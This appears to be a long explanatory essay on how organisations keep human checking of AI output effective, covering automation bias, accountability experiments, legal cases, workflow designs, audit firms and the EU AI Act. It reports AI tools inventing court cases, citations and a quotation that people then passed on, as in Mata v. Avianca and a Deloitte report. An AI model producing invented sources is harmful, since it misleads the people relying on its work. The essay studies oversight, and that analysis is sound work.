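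Rogelberg also reports that participants with an AI employee were 7% more worried about losing their jobs to AI. The March draft reports no such effect in the experiment, only that managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate tend to be more worried, a correlation that might have other causes.

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say in a summary for BCG's research institute that treating AI as an employee did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it. Employers often hope that a name and a job title will make staff more willing to use AI, but even if the harm is confined to some firms, the experiment gives little reason to accept the risk.

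### Whether missing accountability causes complacency

While Wiles and her co-authors changed what managers believed about the author of the work, Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, changed what people believed about their own duty to check it. Le and Kunz ran six experiments with a total of 1,370 participants, all set in imaginary service jobs. One experiment used 160 retail workers.

In the first experiment, participants played a marketing agency employee and approved or rejected four social media posts that an AI had supposedly written for a clothing shop. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order, though only orders over $50 qualified. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The rest read that they were responsible only for basic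 verification and that the posts could go straight to the client.

People who felt less accountable for monitoring the AI scored higher on complacency. More complacent people were more likely to approve the two wrong posts, but no more likely to approve the two correct ones. The link between accountability and errors was modest. For each one-point drop in how accountable people felt, on a seven-point scale, the accompanying increase in complacency raised their odds of approving the wrong opening hours by about 17%.

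Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability for monitoring is the main cause of complacency. Their analysis doesn't quite establish this, because it appears to use how accountable people said they felt rather than which instructions they were randomly assigned. Careful people may both feel accountable and check thoroughly, without one causing the other. The study of pilots by Mosier and her colleagues has the same problem.

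In the first experiment, the instructions barely changed those feelings, which averaged 6.1 out of 7 in the strict group and 5.6 in the other group. The second group was also told that basic verification was enough, so some people in it may have checked less simply because the instructions allowed it. Later experiments produced much larger differences, the largest being 6.3 against 3.6, but the instructions still combined less accountability with less checking.

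Another experiment is closer to the claims office. Participants handled a customer's refund request, and the AI's report didn't mention that a charger was missing. Participants who felt less accountable tended to be more complacent, and this link was clearest when the procedure was long and detailed and they also had several urgent tasks waiting. In the other conditions, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Unclear responsibility may therefore have little effect in an office when work is quiet, but a larger effect when the queue builds up.

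The last experiment made some people answerable for the result and others for following the right steps. Complacency was less closely tied to accepting errors among those answerable for the result. This is plausible, since a handler can satisfy the procedure by opening the file and ticking a box to say she did, without comparing anything.

### Workers who hide their use of AI

Responsibility can be divided between a person and an AI tool only if people disclose that they used one. In the 47-country survey that Lockey and Gillespie describe, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

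Workers may have good reason not to disclose that they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which found that people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. People whose AI use was discovered in another way lost even more trust, but a worker who expects nobody to find out still has an incentive to say nothing.

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer that bans AI tools pastes in a letter from a chatbot. Her team leader reads it assuming that she wrote it and so knows the file. If the chatbot keeps getting the excess wrong, she can't report the pattern without revealing that she used it. She has also taken on all of the responsibility, because she can hardly blame a tool she claims not to have used.

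Some people who use AI also deliver work they couldn't defend. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, reports on a survey of 6,000 digital workers by Glean, a company that sells AI software to offices. Among those who used AI, 69% admitted to behaviour that ranged from delivering work they could not explain if asked to knowingly passing on output they believed was wrong. Separate figures would be more useful, since knowingly passing on an error is much worse. But a person who can't explain her work is poorly placed to answer for it, however much responsibility she accepts.

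### Who paid for invented citations

Courts and clients hold people responsible without asking how responsible they feel. Le and Kunz mention two lawyers whom a court fined for citing cases that an AI had invented. The case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge Kevin Castel decided in New York in June 2023. When the airline Avianca asked the court to dismiss Roberto Mata's injury claim, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it supplied the invented cases. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply.

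LoDuca had read the draft for flow and grammar. He had not looked up any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague with more than 25 years' experience. Avianca's lawyers then said they could not find the decisions, and the court asked for copies. Schwartz got text for the decisions from ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed it with a sworn statement.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made each of them liable for the whole sum, so dividing 100 points among them could not represent the outcome. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but he held that a lawyer who signs a document has to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and that LoDuca had failed to do so because he read none of the cases he cited. Castel also based the penalty on bad faith, and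 wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth when the airline first questioned the cases.

The firm shared the fine because the federal rules normally make a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by its lawyers. English judges have been more specific about what supervisors must do. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a very junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI to produce them. The High Court raised the question of whether those training her had supervised her properly. It also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical and effective measures to ensure that lawyers meet their duties when they use AI, and that judges would in future ask whether those leaders had done so.

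The fake citations in *Mata* led to a fine and also took up the time of Avianca's lawyers, who searched for decisions that did not exist. The airline did not ask for its fees back. Mata's claim failed because it was filed too late, and genuine citations might not have saved it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

Such cases are no longer unusual. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025 and passed 1,000 in 2026. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no firm or supervisor to share the consequences.

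In consultancy, the contract usually determines who pays for errors. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report on the Australian government's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte supplied a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

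Deloitte paid for the correction and refunded part of the fee. Taxpayers paid the rest, and Rudge did an unpaid check that the fee should have covered. The refund settled a dispute between two organisations, but it didn't show which person at Deloitte should have looked up the references, or whether that person had been given time to do it.

The claims office can study its mistakes in this way. For each of the 16 letters it corrected in ten days, it can write down who caused the error, who signed the letter, who could have prevented the error and who faced consequences. Suppose 9 of the 16 stated last year's excess because a technician had connected the tool to an old policy wording. The claim files linked to the same wording, so a handler who compared the letter with the file would have found that they matched. The insurer paid compensation, and the customers each spent an hour on the phone.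 The handlers got written warnings, but neither the technician nor the supplier heard about the errors.

### The moral crumple zone

The position of those nine handlers is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure and protect its reputation, even when that person had little control over what it did.

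One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking that an open valve was shut. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over. The pilots then mishandled the aircraft, but they had suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation normally kept them away from, much as Bainbridge had feared.

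David Woods, an engineer who studied how people work with expert systems, described what he called a double bind in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). When a machine offers a solution for a person to accept or reject, the person remains responsible for the outcome but has less practical authority, because the machine has taken over much of the reasoning. People tend to escape this bind by accepting nearly everything the machine proposes or by ignoring the machine.

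Wiles and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from economics. *Formal authority* is the right to approve, and *real authority* is the control that comes from having the information. The claims handler has formal authority over every letter, but her real authority depends on whether she can see the current policy wording, has time to read it, and can reject a draft without falling behind on her target.

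A useful test of whether someone blamed for an error is in a moral crumple zone is whether a conscientious person with the same time, information and authority could have found the error. LoDuca is not in one, because he could have looked up the cases and had the authority to refuse to sign. A conscientious person in the position of the nine handlers could not have found the error, so they are in a moral crumple zone.

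People can also blame a machine instead of the people who used it. O'Donnell writes that the signs point to a cascade of human errors behind a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran, though many people blamed the AI model Claude. If the machine is blamed, the people who decided how to use it may never have to explain themselves.

### Why someone still has to answer

Handlers who sign off on the tool's work have little reason to check it if they aren't held responsible for its mistakes, unless they care about the customer or take pride in the work. This is a drawback of no longer holding them responsible, even if that might seem fairer.

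The model by Huang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much being held responsible affects checking. In their main illustration, a worker loses 6 points when the finished work is wrong, and a strong checker catches 58% of the tool's errors. She catches only 36% if we remove that loss and change nothing else, and 66% if we double it to 12 points. In this example, removing the penalty therefore lowers her catch rate by 22 percentage points, while doubling it adds only 8. The weak checker catches nothing in any of the three cases, so a larger penalty would only make her worse off.

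In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick randomly varied what students in a simulated flight task were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. This supports the idea that accountability can improve checking, which the experiments by Le and Kunz leave in doubt. However, the pilots in the earlier simulator study didn't improve, so the effect may not extend to every group or every kind of accountability.

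Elish's argument and this reply are compatible if people are held accountable for what they can control. Wiles told HCAMag that a person should own every AI agent and answer for what it does wrong. That is unfair if the owner can't see the agent's error log, change its settings or switch it off, because naming her then only decides in advance who will take the blame. At the claims office, the manager who can have the tool connected to the right policy wording should answer for the nine letters with last year's excess, and the handlers should answer for the sums they could have checked.

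## Changing the workflow so that checks work

Whether a handler could have checked a sum depends partly on how the office arranges her work. The office can change which drafts she sees, what information it shows her, what she must do before approving a draft, and what she gains or loses by checking.

Most of these changes take time, so they are worth making only if they prevent enough errors. An extra minute on each of 400 drafts adds up to 400 minutes a day for the claims office. A wrong letter counts as 360 lost minutes, using the earlier figures of 180 for repairs and 180 for the average harm. The extra minute is therefore worthwhile if handlers catch at least 1.1 more of the day's 20 wrong drafts, an increase of about 5.6 percentage points in the catch rate. The extra minute also reduces the number of letters a handler can review in a day from 40 to 36.

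### Which cases people see

Some drafts may not need a reviewer at all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which the three economists revised in August 2026, offers a rule for choosing them. The rule covers cases with two possible answers, such as true or false, where an AI gives a probability *x* that the answer is "true". *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* then classifies the case correctly. Without a person, the best guess is "true" if *x* is above one half and "false" if it is below, and this guess is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. The rule is to automate the case if

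max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and otherwise to give it to a person.

Suppose the claims office has software that gives each draft a probability of being right. Handlers who see a rating of 0.9 correctly accept or reject 85% of those drafts, so *V*(0.9) = 0.85. Because 0.9 is higher than 0.85, the rule is to send these drafts without review. Of every 100 sent this way, 10 would be wrong, whereas handlers would misjudge 15.

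A person who used the AI's probability perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always follow it. *V*(*x*) falls below max(*x*, 1 − *x*) only if people wrongly overrule the AI too often. The office doesn't need to know why they do so. Once it has measured *V*(*x*), it can also predict how well other ways of dividing the work would perform, as long as people respond only to the probability and not to how the office words it or which other cases it automates.

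### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. They could look things up themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20.

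When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. According to these estimates, people should see only the cases in between.

That September, 2,000 other people each judged eight statements under each of five designs. The accuracy figures in the table cover all statements, including those that nobody reviewed. The times are averages per statement, with unreviewed statements counted as zero.

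| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without the AI | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
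| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Automating the cases where the AI was confident made the results 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people every probability and letting them decide, and took less than half as much human time. Also showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. So almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same ones.

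People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. They had earlier found that professional radiologists judged their own information about right but undervalued the AI's. Perhaps professionals know their own abilities better than amateurs. If so, professionals such as claims handlers may learn more from seeing how often the tool is right than from a lecture on overconfidence.

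People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5, but this made their own judgement only slightly worse.

### What people add to a better model

The researchers then replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and kept the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. Under the rule, people would decide 13.9% of cases, and accuracy would rise to an estimated 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points above full automation. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

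This is a calculation, not a new experiment, and people may respond differently to a model they have learned to trust. It also concerns amateurs checking facts that are mostly available online, whereas a claims handler may know things that aren't in the file.

### When the rule doesn't apply

The AI's probabilities have to be *calibrated*, which means that 90% of the drafts rated 0.9 are right. A tool's raw confidence scores often aren't calibrated, but the office can group drafts with similar scores and replace each score with the share of its group that turned out to be right. The office has to repeat this when the tool or the mix of claims changes, so it still needs people to check some of the drafts that it sends automatically.

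Calibration and *V*(*x*) both require many cases with known answers. If handlers judge 85 of 100 drafts correctly, their true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 91%, so the office can't tell whether it is above 90%. With 400 drafts, the range narrows to between 81% and 88%. The known answers may also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol's answers differed from the answer key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%.

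The basic rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the 15 drafts that handlers misjudge are 5 wrong drafts that they approve and 10 good ones that they needlessly rewrite. The total for sending all 100 drafts unread is 10 × 360 = 3,600 minutes. The total for reviewing them is 3,000 minutes, made up of 1,000 for checking, 1,800 for the 5 wrong letters and 200 for the rewriting. Reviewing is better, even though handlers make more mistakes than the software. If the office ignored the harm to customers and counted only repairs, sending the drafts unread would be better, at 1,800 minutes against 2,100. The method can give mistakes different weights, but the office has to choose those weights before it estimates *V*(*x*).

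In some cases the law rules out full automation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing, particularly those that significantly affect their lives, and that the EU's AI Act requires human supervision in high-impact areas. Neither law defines adequate supervision. A letter refusing to pay for a family's temporary housing could well fall under such rules. The office would have to choose among the designs in which people decide. The experiment suggests three traffic-light signals would work about as well as exact probabilities.

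Fairness may be another reason not to automate. Software can be calibrated across all letters and still be too confident about one group, such as customers whose files contain translated documents. But having a person decide doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions using an algorithmic risk score. They anchored on the score, and in some conditions this widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

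### What people are shown

A warning is probably the easiest remedy, since it takes only seconds to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute ran three experiments in which people classified tissue samples from fictitious patients. An AI advised them on 60 images and made the same kind of mistake throughout. They then classified 25 more images without the AI.

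In the first experiment, with 175 people, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others read that it was right 80% of the time. These statements mean the same thing, but people who read about the errors followed wrong advice less often and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

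The third experiment had 243 participants, some of whom worked without the AI from the start. The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it. A warning can therefore reduce the harm from a faulty tool and still leave people worse off than they would be without the tool. Each person saw only 85 images, so the warning's effect might fade in an office where it appears 40 times a day.

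Explanations seem more promising because they give the reviewer something to check, but a persuasive one can also discourage checking. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who screened 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with written reasons.

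Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The written reasons made screeners follow the recommendation 12 points more often when the AI's objection was a matter of judgement, but made no significant difference when it was factual. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts. However, screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual objections tended to overrule them more often, particularly if they had the reasons, so some may have used the reasons to check the objections.

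A later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI recommendations improved screening both with and without explanations, but that the explanations added nothing to quality. In the 2026 version, quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. With explanations, people wrongly rejected substantially more entries that a panel of experts would have advanced. The versions differ on whether explained advice is better than no advice, but in neither did explanations make the advice more useful. The panel's view is also only an opinion about which ideas deserved another look.

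Other experiments show that the effect of explanations depends on whether the AI is right and who is reading. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. At those rates, explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if they lowered it by more than 17 points when the AI was wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin disease in which clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Non-experts trusted both correct and incorrect written explanations, and found vague ones more convincing.

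The effect of an AI's written explanations also depends on the type of task. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues on visual puzzles and on logic questions from an American law school admission test. On the puzzles, people who read the AI's explanation recovered from 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw only its stated probability. Each group had about 20 people, and the differences in recovery fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). But on the logic questions, people who read an explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone.

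One likely reason is that a reader can compare an explanation of a logic question with the text in front of her, but has to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits five earlier experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, also described by SmarterArticles, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how hard the task and the explanation were. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos says that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

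The claims tool should therefore show the sum next to the policy line it came from, not add a paragraph on why the sum is reasonable. If this saves a handler one minute of searching per letter, it frees 400 minutes a day, even if she catches no more errors. An office can test whether handlers catch more errors by planting the same ones in drafts with and without the policy line.

### What people do before approving

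The office could hide the draft until the handler has worked out the answer herself. This prevents the draft from influencing her, but it brings back some of the work the tool was supposed to save. If handlers spent two minutes working out the sum before the draft appeared, together they would have to catch 2.2 more wrong drafts a day to make up for the time.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. As described earlier, answering first made veterinary radiologists rely less on good advice as well as bad, and it didn't improve American doctors' results. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a computer combining people's own judgements with the AI's probabilities in the best possible way would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% they got by automating the confident cases. An office that can automate may therefore gain little by collecting first answers for every case.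 An office that can't might collect them only for the facts where mistakes do the most harm.

A *forced pause* is a milder version, in which the software briefly withholds the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that designs which make people think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce overreliance. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that such designs still direct people's attention to the one answer the AI recommends and don't help them consider others. Both papers predate current drafting tools, so they are weak evidence of how a pause would affect someone reviewing her thirtieth letter of the day.

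A 30-second pause on every draft would take 200 minutes a day, half of one handler's working time. To justify that time, it would have to help the office catch at least one more wrong draft every two days. But the pause doesn't require the handler to open the file, and she may look at her phone instead.

The office could instead require an action that is difficult to do without checking. *Known Good, Known Bad* proposes having people recompute quantities from the original inputs and quote the evidence where an answer goes wrong, but it doesn't test whether this helps in an office. At the claims office, the approve button could stay locked until the handler has typed in the excess from the policy, with the draft's figure hidden so that she can't copy it. This works only if she can see the current policy wording, which the handlers of the nine letters with last year's excess could not.

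### What people gain or lose by checking

A required step soon becomes a formality if people don't have time to do it properly. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI systems, reports repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers sign off without really checking when they have too much work or the output is fluent enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also warns that people who must approve every decision end up rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

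One remedy is to limit how many items each person reviews. If the claims office reduced the daily target from 40 letters to 30, handlers would have over 13 minutes for each one, but the office would need three or four more handlers to send 400 letters. To justify the extra time, the catch rate would have to rise from 70% to about 89%. Three more minutes per letter seems unlikely to raise it that much, unless handlers are currently so rushed that they skip whole checks. Removing low-risk letters from the queue would give handlers the same extra time without new staff.

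The case for a particular limit rests mostly on arithmetic like this and on the models of effort described earlier. *LAAF* notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have used simulated conditions. To find out whether a limit works, an office should apply it to a random half of its handlers and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

*Rotation* moves people between checking and other work before their attention fades. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events is a reason to try it, although reading letters is more varied than watching a dial. Handlers could alternate between reviewing drafts and writing letters themselves, which would also keep their skills in use. If each handler wrote 4 of her 40 letters herself, at 20 minutes each instead of 10, this would add 400 minutes of work a day across the office. Spending an extra minute on each draft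 would add the same amount, and the office could test rotation in the same way.

The office can also stop penalising handlers for finding mistakes. Reviewing a wrong draft and rewriting it from scratch takes 30 minutes, the same as reviewing three good ones, so the rewritten letter could count as three towards the target. To avoid rewarding false alarms, the team leader would check a sample of the reported errors, which adds almost no work.

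Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, money affected how much people overrelied on the AI, but the bonus in the emissions experiment made no meaningful difference. A small office might do better to tell handlers what happens to their letters, since they now seldom learn of the errors they miss. Making them formally accountable for checking may also help, if they have the time and information to do it.

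### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can check every letter without fatigue or pressure to meet a quota. The software company that doubled its pull requests already relies heavily on AI reviewers, which have become good at finding known bugs and errors in policy research.

AI tools can also give useful criticism on work that has no answer key. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research papers by AI and by well-paid experts. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. However, the preferred reviews didn't necessarily find more errors, and the comparison didn't test how introducing an AI reviewer affects human checking in a workplace.

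Suppose the claims office has a second AI check each letter after the handler approves it. Handlers catch 14 of the day's 20 wrong drafts, leaving 6. The AI finds 80% of all errors, so it would miss 4 of the 20. If its misses are unrelated to the handlers', it finds 4.8 of the remaining 6, and 1.2 wrong letters a day go out. If the handlers also miss all 4 of the errors it misses, 4 go out.

The second case is a real possibility if both AIs use the same model or read the same documents, such as last year's policy wording. So the office should give the second AI the current policy and the original file, and preferably use a different model from the one that wrote the draft.

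Handlers may also check less once they know that a second AI will check after them. If they stopped checking, the second AI would still catch 16 of the 20 errors, and 4 wrong letters would go out instead of today's 6. But an AI that found only 60% of errors would let 8 through, 2 more than today. Adding a second AI is safe only if it catches at least as many errors by itself as the handlers do now, or if tests show that the handlers keep checking.

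False alarms also take time. If the AI flagged 5% of the good letters, handlers would have about 20 false alarms a day to look into, plus about 5 real errors. At five minutes each, these would take about 125 minutes a day. Preventing 4.8 wrong letters saves more than 1,700 minutes, so the second AI would be well worth using even if it found far fewer errors, as long as the handlers kept checking.

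## Auditing human oversight

The claims office could lock the approve button, cut the daily target and add a second AI, and a year later still not know whether it sends fewer wrong letters. To find out, it needs an audit, a periodic examination by someone who doesn't do the checking. An auditor can ask whether a checking procedure exists, whether staff follow it and whether it catches errors, and each question needs its own evidence.

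| Question | Evidence that answers it | Example from the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Does a procedure exist? | Written rules, job descriptions, training material | A rule that handlers compare every sum with the file |
| Do staff follow it? | System records, observation, interviews | Handlers opened 98% of letters before approving them |
| Does it catch errors? | Planted errors, rechecks of finished work | Handlers found 70% of planted errors |

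The nine letters that stated last year's excess show how much the answers can differ. Every handler may have followed the office's rule, but the claim files linked to the same outdated policy wording.

Audits tend to examine policies and software records without measuring how many errors reviewers catch, mainly because the policies and records already exist. To measure the errors caught, an auditor has to know which letters are wrong. Finding out takes qualified people weeks, and the result may embarrass whoever ordered the audit. Laws and professional standards reinforce the habit because they mostly require an organisation to have things such as a trained reviewer or a log.

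### What the largest audit firms measured

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates the UK firms that audit companies' accounts. In June 2025 it published a review of how the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools. The firms used these tools, some of which included AI, to assess risks or gather evidence, for example by scanning all of a company's transactions for unusual ones. The review excluded generative AI because the firms then used it only for aids such as chatbots.

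The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six audit firms it reviewed had a process for certifying a tool before auditors used it, though some had no written policy for it. All six tested whether tools worked as intended. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form, while the others relied on training and guidance to cover them.

The firms checked much less once a tool was in use. They counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to work out how many licences they needed. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. One firm compared usage with targets, but a harmful tool could meet those targets if enough people used it. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) says that firm had indicators of the tools' contribution to quality, but the FRC mentions only usage rates.

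The evidence is from 2024, so the firms may have improved since. The FRC relied on the firms' answers, meetings, policy documents and a small sample of tools, and it didn't test whether auditors notice when a tool is wrong.

KPMG UK is the only firm whose reply is on record. Its head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, told Accountancy Age that assessing AI's effect on audit quality is "a subjective matter". She also said that KPMG carefully monitors the adoption of its tools and wants every auditor to use AI on every engagement.

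The quality of a whole audit usually becomes visible only when an inspector reopens the file, and the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers just 10 to 20 inspections at each of the six firms. Suppose inspectors reviewed 20 of a firm's audits and found that 9 of the 10 that used an AI tool were good, compared with 8 of the 10 that didn't. A difference of one audit is too small to show that the tool helped. Teams may also use the tool on easier clients, which would make it look more effective than it is.

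A firm can measure how often auditors catch what an AI summary omits. It can take a set of contracts with known problems, prepare an AI summary that leaves one problem out, and count how many auditors notice. This measure is narrow, but it involves little subjective judgment and bears directly on whether human review works.

### The regulator's guidance on generative AI

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance for audit firms on generative AI and on AI agents. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories:

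- **Deficient output.** The tool invents, omits or distorts something, reasons badly or contradicts itself.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound but the auditor misreads it. For example, she takes a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in them, and overlooks other obligations.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's own method uses the tool in a way that breaches auditing standards, even if the output is right and the auditor follows instructions.

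Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through the tool's design, testing before release, staff training and rules, and human review. The FRC lets them trade these off, so a tool that does well in tests may need less review.

The quality of human review matters more than it first appears. In one of the FRC's worked examples, an AI tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes herself. Because she does, the firm accepts more mistakes from the tool than it otherwise would. If auditors start to skim the minutes, the tool is no longer good enough, even though it is still certified.

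In the other example, a tool scores sales contracts for risk and the auditor examines those with high scores. Nobody reviews the scores one by one. The FRC wants audit teams to stay alert for signs that the remaining contracts are riskier than expected, but people who read only the high-scoring contracts will seldom see such signs. It would be safer to also examine a random sample of the remaining contracts.

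The FRC's guidance is more specific about who should review than about how well they should do it. Reviewers need enough expertise to spot likely mistakes, and they should judge whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know of the company. They may first need to form their own view of some of it. The FRC also tells firms to train staff about automation bias and ways to avoid it, but doesn't describe any. A commentator quoted by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, was disappointed to find so little on the subject compared with the detail on process and compliance.

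The FRC says that tracking a tool's failures and their effect on audit quality "may provide valuable information", but it sets no measure, frequency or pass mark. It lists reasons to certify a tool again, including an update that changes its performance, a new use or observed problems. A firm could follow all of this and still not know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

The FRC states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that the human auditor is always accountable for the audit. It also says that it did not write the guidance in response to known failings.

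The FRC's annual review reports that, by July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation, though inspectors had seen little of this in the audits they examined. The regulator plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor this use, which should show whether they have begun to measure anything beyond how much the tools are used.

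The same annual review has some evidence on how far good procedures lead to good work, because the FRC inspects firms' quality systems as well as individual audits. It reported no findings about KPMG's system but found weaknesses in how KPMG's teams audited impairment (falls in the value of a company's assets). BDO had findings in more areas of its system than any other large firm, and only half of its inspected audits were good or needed no more than limited improvements. Evidence from six firms is only suggestive, but it fits the FRC's conclusion that better systems don't yet consistently produce good audits.

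### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the *provider*, which develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The main duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

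Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months. If they use the system in a workplace, they must also inform the affected workers and their representatives.

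An auditor could confirm most of this from a training record, an override button and a folder of logs. Neither article sets a required catch rate. The duty on automation bias is especially hard to audit because a provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, which the tissue-sample experiments suggest is only a partial remedy. Many causes of overreliance are also outside the provider's control. For example, the supplier of the claims tool didn't choose the target of 40 letters a day. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time to check, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

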